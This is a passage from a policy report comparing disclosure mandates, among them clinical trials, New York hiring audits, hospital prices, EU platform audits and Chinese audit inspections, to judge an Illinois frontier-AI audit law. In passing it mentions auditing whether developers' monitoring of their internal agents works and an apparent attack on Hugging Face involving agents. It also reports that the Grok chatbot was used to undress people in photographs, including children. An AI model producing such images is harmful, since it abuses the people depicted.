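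AI developers also have no opposition party. The challenger in Viçosa paid for pamphlets because he stood to get the mayor's job. A rival AI company could win customers by advertising a competitor's failings, but it will have to publish its own audit the same year and may fear retaliation. Journalists and campaign groups can spread a finding, as Brazilian radio stations did, although a technical finding about monitoring software will be harder to explain on air than a road that cost five times too much.

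Companies also don't face elections, which made the Puerto Rican reports effective. The closest equivalents may be the launch of an important model, a large contract or a share offering, when outsiders are deciding whether to trust the company. Illinois requires an annual audit but doesn't tie publication to any of these events. A developer could publish an unfavorable report well after the launch it concerned, when fewer people had a decision to make.

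The biggest difference from AI audits may be who the auditors are and who chooses them. Brazil's auditors were public employees hired through competitive examinations, and the lottery chose whom they audited, so mayors could not pick a more lenient team. In Illinois, the AI developer chooses and pays its auditor. England's system is between the two, with private firms doing the audits but a central body appointing them for nearly all councils. Legislators could copy that system for AI without creating a public audit office. It wouldn't produce more auditors, though, and England ran short of them even in a profession far older than AI auditing.

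Mozambique's security service withheld documents from Kroll by calling them classified, and an AI developer can make similar claims about cybersecurity or national security, sometimes with better reason. Companies also generally have a stronger claim to privacy than governments, because governments spend public money and companies have trade secrets to protect from competitors.

Like cities and indebted governments, developers need other people's money. Training frontier models has required enormous sums from outside investors, and a bank or stock exchange could refuse to help a developer raise more until it published its audit. Experience in the American bond market suggests that developers would quickly promise to publish, but that someone would have to check whether they kept their promises. It also suggests that the demand would lose much of its force once a developer earned enough to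 pay for its own computers.

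## What happened when companies had to publish findings about themselves?

Companies already have to publish clinical trial results, hospital prices, pay gaps and audits of their algorithms. Almost every company complies with some of these laws, but many don't comply with others. The difference seems to depend at least as much on whether outsiders can tell who should have published, and by when, as on the size of the fine.

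### Clinical trials: a public register but no fines

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. The sponsors, which may be companies or universities, usually have a year to do this after collecting the final data on the trial's main outcome. A company whose drug failed has a commercial reason to withhold the results, and doctors who see only the successful trials will overrate the drug.

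For years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did little to enforce the reporting duty. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the agency could not enforce it until it issued a detailed rule in 2016 that allowed for fines. A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for more than 30 days can be fined $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

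DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured compliance under the new rule in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Using the register's data from September 2019, they identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of these trials on time and for 64% in total, counting late reports. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

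Companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities, the opposite of what one would expect if commercial secrecy were the main obstacle. Sponsors that ran many trials were also far more likely to comply than those that ran few. Many results were probably missing through neglect, since a large drug company has staff whose job is regulatory paperwork, while a hospital researcher running a single trial may not know the deadline exists.

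The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to the drug company Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had announced no fines.

The law probably still made some difference. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials on the American register that had ended more than 13 months earlier but had no results there, about nine in ten of those due. By the study's count, US law required results from only four of them. But comparing that record with the 64% in the American study exaggerates the law's effect, because British universities had less reason to use a foreign register and may have published their results elsewhere.

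Results missing from the register may still appear in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that researchers at seven universities had posted summary results on the register for 46% of trials completed between 2014 and 2017, but had published journal articles on 69%. Articles are a weaker safeguard than the register, though, because researchers can choose which outcomes to emphasise in them.

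The law's great advantage is that outsiders can check compliance. Sponsors have to register a trial near its start, so anyone can see which finished trials have no results. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for public audits of who was withholding results. His group at Oxford later built a website that lists overdue trials by sponsor, and the 2020 study came out of that work.

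### Hiring algorithms: nobody knows who has to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to an AI audit mandate. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year and post a summary on their websites. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Employers must publish the ratio even if it is low, but the law doesn't forbid a low ratio.

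For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers during the law's first autumn. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, and 13 employers had posted the separate notice that tells applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

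The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, think its tool falls outside the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have a bad audit that it prefers not to post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

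Dye described this situation in theory, where a company with bad news can hide among companies that have no news. There is some evidence that employers did this. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 ratio, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups and then taken it down before the students began their search. All of this is what one would expect if employers were publishing only good audits, though Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove they were.

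An employer with a bad audit may also have had a sound financial reason to withhold it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, so withholding an audit for a year would cost at most about $547,500 if the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing the audit would help the plaintiffs. A frontier developer might make the same calculation about an audit that described a dangerous lapse.

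Later counts found more audits but no sign that publication had become normal. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, much of which the law may not cover. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

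Many of the published audits also lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 threshold could often fall below it once those applicants were included.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints before enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. This was unlikely to work because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (dates from DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

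RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble enforcing the law against employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

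Illinois should avoid much of this confusion. Its act applies to a few very large companies, which must register with the state, and its thresholds are numbers rather than descriptions of how much a manager relies on a score. But a private company's revenue and computing power aren't always public, so outsiders might still be unsure whether the act covers a developer near the thresholds.

### Hospital prices: compliance before and after the fine rose

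Since January 2021 a federal rule has required US hospitals to publish the prices they negotiate with each insurer in a machine-readable file, along with a simpler list of prices for 300 common services for patients. Hospitals know these prices without an audit, but many would rather not reveal them. An insurer that learns what its competitors pay may demand the same discount.

In the first year, the maximum fine was $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, for a hospital of any size. From January 2022, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, kept that maximum for hospitals with 30 or fewer beds and raised it for larger ones to $10 per bed per day, up to $5,500 a day. A large hospital could then be fined $2,007,500 for a year of noncompliance, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Set to Crack Down on Hospitals that Drag Their Feet* (2022).

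Edward Kong and co-author Ji compared 4,377 hospitals before and after the change. Compliance rose from 70.4% in 2021 to 87.7% in 2022, while the average maximum fine rose to about $511,000, or 0.49% of a hospital's revenue (OR Manager, 2023).

Another of the researchers' results suggests that the fines explain only part of the improvement. The new fine depended on the number of beds, so the researchers could check whether hospitals facing larger increases improved more. They did, by 2.9 percentage points for each additional $500,000 (Medical Xpress, 2023). The average increase was about $400,000, which at that rate would account for only 2.3 of the 17.3 points. The rest may have come from hospitals having had time to prepare their files. Or the higher fines may have persuaded even hospitals facing small increases that the government was serious, an effect that a comparison between hospitals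 can't detect.

The researchers calculated from the same estimate that raising hospitals' compliance to 95% through fines alone would take another $1.4 million in potential penalties per hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Financial penalties increased hospitals’ price transparency compliance*.

CMS rarely imposed the fines. By early June 2022 it had sent 352 warnings, asked for 157 corrective plans, and closed more than 170 cases as resolved (Holland & Knight's *Price Transparency Rule sparks noncompliance fines* (2022)). It had fined two hospitals, both in Georgia, after they failed to submit corrective plans. A health care lawyer told Advisory Board (2022) that larger hospital systems considered the fines "pretty low" compared with the harm that disclosure might do them in negotiations with insurers. Most hospitals that heard from CMS seem to have complied without a fine,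 but a hospital with more to lose from disclosure could pay the fine instead.

Estimates of how many hospitals comply with the federal price transparency rule vary widely depending on who does the assessment. In CMS's first review, 30% of 235 hospitals had posted an adequate computer-readable file, and in 2022 the agency judged 70% of a larger sample compliant (RevCycleIntelligence's *CMS Eyes Stricter Enforcement of Hospital Price Transparency Compliance*). A campaign group that checked each hospital against every requirement put the rate at 5.6% in July 2021 and 16% about a year later (RevCycleIntelligence's *Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Lags Nearly 20 Months Later*). A separate study found that 6% met all the requirements (described in Lown Institute's *Hospital price transparency still lags a year after new rule*).

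These counts differ mainly because a hospital can post a large file with many of the prices missing. All but Kong and Ji's suggest low compliance at the start, and those that cover both years show improvement. But in November 2024 the federal health department's inspector general reported that 37 of 100 sampled hospitals were not complying, and estimated that 46% of hospitals nationally were not.

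AI audits will raise the same measurement problem. A simple tally of published reports would count a developer that blacked out its report's most important page the same as one that removed nothing.

### Two British duties

Britain requires large employers to publish two kinds of information about themselves, and they comply with one duty much better than the other.

Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay every year, along with a few related figures. The figures go on a government website that anyone can search. A large gap is embarrassing, and newspapers rank employers by it, but nearly all employers file. In the first year, about 10,000 filed by the deadline, and the equality regulator then wrote to roughly 1,500 that it thought were late. By August 2018 it said that every employer it had identified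 had filed.

The regulations set no fine for missing the deadline. The regulator has to open an investigation and, if necessary, go to court, where an employer that defies an order can face an unlimited fine. In practice, a letter has usually been enough to make employers comply.

The threat of enforcement did seem to matter. In March 2020, less than two weeks before the deadline for companies, the government suspended enforcement because of the pandemic, and only about half the usual number of employers filed on time. The pandemic itself may also have contributed, since many personnel departments had more urgent work that spring.

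The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires any business that operates in the UK and has a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement every year on what it has done to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Even so, the government's independent review of the act, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the businesses covered were not complying at all.

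That figure was an estimate because the government had no list of the businesses covered. The statements had no set format or common deadline, and companies posted them on their own websites. The government opened a central register in 2021, but using it is voluntary. The only sanction is a court order, which no minister had sought by the time of the review.

Neither the pay gap duty nor the slavery statement duty came with a routine fine, so fines can't explain why the pay gap duty worked so much better. The pay gap regulator could work out which employers were late and write to them, but nobody could do that for slavery statements. Pay figures are also much easier to produce, since an employer can calculate them from its payroll, while a retailer may not know who picked the cotton in its shirts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a company can meet the slavery statement duty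 with one sentence admitting that it took no steps.

Employers calculate their own pay gaps, and no auditor checks them. In the first years, some filed figures that were mathematically impossible. A regulator that checks only that forms arrive can achieve nearly full compliance without learning whether they are accurate.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

The closest existing parallel to the Illinois audit is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether the company obeyed the act's rules on matters such as illegal content, complaints and advertising, and whether it met its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to children and elections. As in Illinois, the company chooses the auditor.

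The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to the auditor's recommendations. If it removes anything from the public version, it must give the full report to the European Commission and the national regulator. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

Almost every company required to publish an audit report under the EU's Digital Services Act has done so. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) covers all 19 services that had to report in the first round. In the second round, 23 of 25 had published by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The exceptions were the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX. They may not have been late, because a company's deadlines run from the date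 the Commission brings it under the rules, which for these two was mid-2024.

Companies have taken most of the time they are allowed before publishing audit reports. The published audit of X, formerly Twitter, is dated 27 August 2024, and Google signed its management statement for the Google Play audit on 27 August 2025 (Google, 2025). In both years the reports came out around the end of November, when the findings were at least three months old and some described conduct from more than a year earlier.

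The Commission publishes a list of every service the rules cover, so anyone can notice a missing report. It added ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, with duties that begin at the end of December (Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI should therefore have to publish an audit by about early 2028, perhaps before any report appears in Illinois. That audit will cover topics such as minors, mental health and elections, but it won't test the company's framework for catastrophic risk.

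#### What the auditors found

Companies that chose and paid their own auditors still had to publish plenty of criticism. About 84% of the reports reached a negative overall opinion in 2024, as did 19 of 23 in 2025. Failing a single obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative, so these figures make compliance look worse than it was. KPMG found that 11% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Auditors most often criticised how platforms handled reports of illegal content and told users about their decisions.

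KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms and has an interest in the system appearing to work. Its percentages for positive, qualified and negative conclusions add up to 100, so they leave out the cases in which an auditor declined to reach a conclusion. In the first round, nine of the 19 reports contained several of these disclaimers of opinion, which English auditors also used to clear their backlog of council accounts.

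Some disclaimers reflected missing evidence, but many followed advice from an association of large audit firms. It had told its members that they should often give no opinion on an obligation if the Commission was already investigating the company over it. Its stated reason was that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, auditors are most likely to give no opinion where there is most reason for concern.

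FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this advice. It was the only auditor to find that a platform had failed in its duties on systemic risk. For example, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission, which was already investigating it, might interpret the law differently. X then hired BDO, a member of the association. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, and KPMG found no negative conclusion on any individual obligation in BDO's report.

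Albert treats the change as a sign that companies can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one. That seems a fair reading of X's case, although companies can change auditors for innocent reasons, and some EU laws on other kinds of audit require them to do so periodically. AliExpress, which used KPMG in the first round, also changed auditors afterwards. By 2026 it was using FTI, which reported that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. So companies don't always end up with a gentler auditor, but neither the DSA nor the Illinois act stops them from looking for one.

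The 2026 reports were still coming out in early December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that auditors were still avoiding subjects under investigation. KPMG gave no assessment of how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the fashion retailer Shein. FTI was again more willing to criticise, rating Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Several platforms had also changed how they score their own risks, which made it harder to compare years.

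#### How good are the audits?

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Albert read all 19 reports and found that on systemic risk the auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had written a risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. The DSA also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature that could seriously affect those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three said that a particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Saying so would have required them to decide how much risk was too much.

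An Illinois auditor could easily fall into the same habit, because checking that a developer has a procedure for monitoring its internal agents is easier than finding out whether the monitoring works, and less likely to annoy the client.

Researchers also had trouble working out how the auditors had reached their conclusions. Even KPMG says that the reports described their tests inconsistently. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should sample actual posts and check how the platform dealt with them. A sample drawn after moderation leaves out everything the platform has already deleted. The equivalent for AI would be to sample records of what a developer's agents did, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack.

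#### How much did companies redact?

Companies seem to have redacted little, at least visibly. In the first round of risk assessments, which platforms publish alongside the audits, only TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. The other companies appear to have either published in full or removed text without marking it. Sceptics suggested the documents were too vague to contain anything worth hiding.

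I have found no equivalent count for the audit reports.

The published audit of X by FTI Consulting (2024) leaves the auditors' names blank, which protects individuals without hiding a finding, but the Illinois act requires the report to name the people who worked on it.

The European Commission has since told companies to redact only in exceptional cases, to mark each redaction visibly and to justify it in a statement of reasons. Regulators receive the complete text, so they could in principle compare it with the published version, but it is less clear that anyone does. After the Commission refused a September 2023 request for a platform's risk assessment, the European Ombudsman asked whether it checked for late publication and excessive redaction, and took the preliminary view that the Commission was wrong to presume that such a report should stay secret. The Commission kept its position,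 partly because it said it had to protect the purpose of the audit.

### What goes with high compliance

| Duty | Is there a list of who must publish? | Fixed form and date? | Can outsiders spot a breach? | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audits | Yes | Standard conclusions; three months after receipt | Usually | 19 of 19 in 2024; 23 of 25 by December 2025 |
| British pay gaps | Regulator identifies employers | Yes | Usually | Nearly all |
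| US hospital prices | Hospitals are easy to identify | Mostly | A missing file, yes; missing prices, with effort | 88% or 16% in 2022, depending on the test |
| US clinical trials | Public register of trials | Yes | Usually | 41% on time, 64% in total, in 2019 |
| British slavery statements | No | No | Rarely | About 60% in 2019 |
| New York hiring audits | No | Annual, but no standard format | Rarely | 5% of employers checked; true rate unknown |

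The publication duties with the best compliance records apply to a known set of companies, set a standard form and a deadline, and make it obvious when a company hasn't published. Clinical trial reporting has all of these features too, yet more than a third of the results due were missing. This may be because the FDA pursued very few sponsors, while the British regulator wrote to every employer it thought was late.

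Frontier developers are few enough that an official could phone each one, so Illinois may well get nearly all its reports published. The weak point is still that Illinois sets no deadline for the auditor's report, and the deadline for publication starts only when the developer receives that report. The DSA's publication deadline also starts on receipt, but the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, and the Commission tracks when each company's duties began.

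These comparisons are not experiments, and the laws differ in many ways at once. Legislators who care enough to draw up a list of companies may also be more likely to fund enforcement. The compliance rates also measure different things, from publishing a few payroll figures to publishing an audit hundreds of pages long. The best evidence comes from changes within a single law, such as the larger fines for bigger hospitals and the suspension of pay gap enforcement in 2020, but both changes coincided with other events that could have affected compliance.

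## Is political resistance harder to overcome than commercial resistance?

Political resistance is not reliably harder to overcome than commercial resistance. China kept American audit inspectors out for political reasons, but let them in two years after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. American oil companies fought a disclosure rule for commercial reasons and delayed it for more than a decade. The motive seems to matter less than whether those resisting, or a powerful ally, can change the rule.

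### How the two might differ

Resistance to disclosure is commercial when opponents fear losing money, customers or secrets, or increasing their legal exposure. American hospitals that hid their prices, for example, feared that disclosure would weaken their position in negotiations with insurers. Resistance is political when opponents fear losing office, power or sovereignty, or damaging a political cause. Mozambique's governing party had political reasons to keep quiet about the hidden loans.

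A company would probably resist mostly within the rule, by delaying, redacting heavily, publishing few details, or paying the fine if that is cheaper. Political opponents of the rule are more likely to attack the rule itself, by repealing it, openly defying it, or cutting the regulator's budget.

This suggests the hypothesis that a commercial resister will give in once withholding costs more than publishing, so a regulator can win by raising the fine. A political resister may accept the loss because it values sovereignty or staying in office more than money, or it may get rid of the rule.

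But companies can lobby for repeal too, and a fine large enough to make them publish can give them more reason to. Suppose publishing its audit would cost a developer $20 million a year in lost contracts and lawsuits, and the fine for withholding it is $3 million a year. The developer withholds the audit and pays the fine, so repeal would save it only $3 million a year. If legislators raise the fine to $50 million a year, the developer publishes, and repeal would save it $20 million a year.

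### China lets the inspectors in

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers to check whether the firm did its job properly. For years they could not do this freely in China, where the authorities cited state secrets laws, among other objections, according to DLA Piper (2022). Some of the listed companies were state-owned, and others held data on hundreds of millions of Chinese citizens. The companies probably had more to gain from cooperating, since they wanted American investors.

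American officials put up with this until Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

By 13 December 2022, the SEC had named 173 companies at risk, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. Chinese regulators had signed an agreement that August which, as written, gave US inspectors everything they wanted. To test it, the PCAOB sent 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They chose eight clients of KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC's Hong Kong affiliate, including state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, and examined their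 audits. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* reports that the inspectors reviewed documents, conducted interviews and took testimony. They found numerous deficiencies in the audits.

On 15 December, the PCAOB announced that it had complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese accounting firms for the first time. This reset the countdown to delisting for more than 200 companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022). Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in pleasing Congress, but the timing supports her claim. China had held out through years of negotiation and gave way only when its largest technology companies stood to lose their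 American listings.

China also protected some of what it cared about. Two weeks before the August agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the expense and the small share of their trading that happened there. Whatever the real reason, they lost little by leaving, because investors could still buy their shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Alibaba had much more to lose. A purely commercial resister might also have given up the American listings that were worth little and cooperated to keep the valuable ones.

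China also conceded inspection, which is less than full publication. The PCAOB publishes reports on the audit firms, but these don't name the companies whose audits it criticises. A government that would never release a sensitive document may still let a foreign official read it.

The arrangement still has to be maintained. In October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior financial regulators. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes this as the first such visit by a head of the board, at a time when Washington was scrutinizing the 2022 agreement more closely. The PCAOB can restart the countdown if China obstructs it again, but it needs enough inspectors to detect obstruction. The SEC (2026) approved a 9.4% cut in the board's budget for the year, citing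 the burden on business. There is no sign so far that the cut has weakened the Chinese inspections.

### The oil companies get the rule rewritten

In section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make listed oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. Citizens of an oil-producing country could then compare what companies reported paying with what their government reported receiving.

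The companies objected mainly on commercial grounds. They said that competitors without an American listing would learn their terms, and that some host governments forbade disclosure, so they might lose their business there if they obeyed the SEC.

The SEC issued its first rule in 2012, and the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. The SEC refused to suspend the rule during the case, saying they hadn't shown "imminent, irreparable harm" (*SEC rules against resource firms over Dodd-Frank*). In July 2013 a federal judge struck the rule down. He held that the SEC had misread the statute as requiring it to publish each company's report, and had not properly justified its refusal to exempt countries that ban disclosure. Illinois legislators avoided the first problem because their act explicitly requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

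The SEC adopted a second version on 27 June 2016, as Oil & Gas 360 reported, after the charity Oxfam America sued it for taking too long. The delay left the rule open to cancellation under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress cancel recent rules by simple majority and bars the agency from then issuing one that is "substantially the same". Republicans won the White House that November and kept control of Congress. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the rule, and President Trump signed the resolution in February 2017.

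Section 1504 was still law, so the SEC had to write another rule without repeating the last one. It did so in December 2020, "after two failed iterations" (Nicodemus, 2020). The third version exempts many smaller and recently listed companies. It also lets a company omit payments it couldn't disclose without breaking an existing contract, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The 2016 rule required figures for each project, roughly contract by contract. The new rule lets companies combine projects across a wide area, which makes a suspicious payment much harder to spot.

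Companies began filing under the new rule in 2024, 14 years after Congress passed the law. Reports on 2024 were due on 29 September 2025 (Tucker and Holmes, 2025, *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers*), almost nine months after the year ended, compared with about five months under the cancelled rule. Senator Ben Cardin, who had helped write section 1504, proposed amending it in 2024 through the *1504 Modernization Act*, but the Senate bill did not pass.

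BP and Shell, both members of the American Petroleum Institute, had been publishing similar payments for each project under British law since 2016, and neither gave up its London listing over the requirement. This suggests that oil companies could tolerate disclosure when they had little chance of getting it repealed.

The resistance may not have been purely commercial, since some host governments had political reasons to want secrecy and the companies depended on those governments. Many Republicans also disliked the rule on principle. But the companies fought the rule mainly by political means, which worked better than redacting reports or paying fines could have. Business groups seem to be having similar success against the SEC's climate disclosure rule. They and Republican state attorneys general challenged it in court, the commission stopped defending it after Republicans took over, and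 in May 2026 it proposed repeal (Newsday).

### X appeals and complies

The European Commission's dispute with X involves both political and commercial motives. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* divides it into €45 million for paid checkmarks that misled users about whose identity X had verified, €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data, and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements. Most of the fine therefore concerned information that X was supposed to make available, but this did not include audit findings, because X had published its DSA audits.

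X appealed in February 2026, alleging that the Commission had violated its right to due process. ADF International, a conservative legal group supporting the appeal, called the fine an attack on a free speech platform, according to *Elon Musk's X challenges EU over €120 million fine*, an article by the campaigning outlet LifeSiteNews.

Meanwhile, X did much of what the Commission asked. By the March deadline, it had either paid the fine or guaranteed payment, though a Commission spokesman declined to say which (Philenews' *Έλον Μασκ*). It relabelled its checkmarks "premium" (Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*). It also proposed a better advertising archive and free data for eligible researchers, with an outside audit of the changes. Further violations could have brought periodic penalties on top of the fine (eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance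 Decision*).

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act and gave X six months to carry it out. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Nobody will know before early 2027 whether the plan worked.

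X may also have found an easier way to comply without revealing much. In late 2025 and early 2026, its users got the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok is made by Elon Musk's xAI, which bought X in 2025. X's three risk reports never assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). A regulator that checked only whether the reports had been published would have missed this omission.

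#### Washington takes X's side

The American government treated the fine as a political matter from the start. Vice President JD Vance said the Commission was punishing X "for not engaging in censorship" (International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*). Later that December, the State Department announced visa bans on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner whom an American official called the "mastermind" of the DSA. Another was Imran Ahmed, according to DW. He heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches harmful content on social media. A company's political allies can therefore pressure the people who read disclosures, as well as the regulator.

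In September 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side. *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (US Department of Justice, 2026) mainly disputes the Commission's jurisdiction and its decision to hold Musk and his separate companies jointly responsible. It gives little space to whether X's advertising archive was good enough. The court must first decide whether the United States has enough of an interest to take part. The Commission says it is ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

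So far, American support has made enforcement more contentious without stopping it. The Commission has since imposed larger fines on the Chinese-owned shopping platforms AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million) (inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*). The breaches were different, so the larger amounts aren't evidence that the Commission treated X leniently.

Meta, which also faced the Commission, promised to simplify how users report illegal content and to let them argue their case when it removes their posts. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts Meta's potential fine at more than €12 billion. Musk speaks far more defiantly in public than Meta does, but his company has made concessions too.

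### Does the motive matter?

A sceptic could object that nobody can observe motives and that resisters give whichever reason sounds best. China cited state secrets, the oil companies competitive harm, and X's supporters free speech. Any of these reasons might be sincere, but a simpler account fits all three cases. The resister compares the consequences of publishing and withholding, and considers whether it has allies who can change the rule. China couldn't repeal an American statute, so it gave way. The oil companies had allies in Congress. X has an ally in the White House but none in Brussels, so it is complying while it waits for a court ruling.

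The objection is mostly right, but motive is still worth asking about because it can show who bears the losses from secrecy. A company that withholds a report pays its own fine, while officials can often pass the losses on to other people. Mozambique's government never fully accounted for its hidden loans, even while it went without regular IMF lending. Citizens bore much of that loss, while the officials who could have explained the loans risked prison by doing so. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a political resister accepting a heavy loss to keep a secret, but it can also be explained by losses alone if we count what the decision-makers themselves stood to lose.

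A company executive can likewise hide a finding to protect his own reputation while shareholders bear the penalty. Brazil avoided this problem by having federal officials publish the municipal audits, so a mayor's reasons for objecting didn't matter.

### Where AI developers fit

Most AI developers seem to resist for commercial rather than political reasons. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts from its agents' reasoning in the public report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, and both signed the EU's whole Code of Practice. Developers also need investors and business customers, some of whom may start asking to see audits. Musk is fighting the European Commission over X, but xAI still signed the code's safety chapter, so his objection to European regulation evidently doesn't extend to every disclosure duty.

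The evidence for political resistance is mainly the money that Meta and OpenAI's president have put into super PACs. But the oil companies also used political means to protect commercial interests, so political spending doesn't establish a political motive. Some donors may sincerely believe that regulation would give China the lead in AI or slow a technology the world badly needs. A developer whose leaders believe this might refuse to publish even if publishing would do little harm to its business. No developer has yet faced an audit mandate that would test this.

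I suspect most developers will behave like the oil companies, trying to change the rules and complying with those they can't change. If so, an audit mandate is most vulnerable before the first reports appear, when nobody yet depends on them, and after an election. Illinois has given developers until 2028 to comply, which leaves them plenty of time to seek a weaker federal law that would replace the state's.

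### When a government sees its developers as national assets

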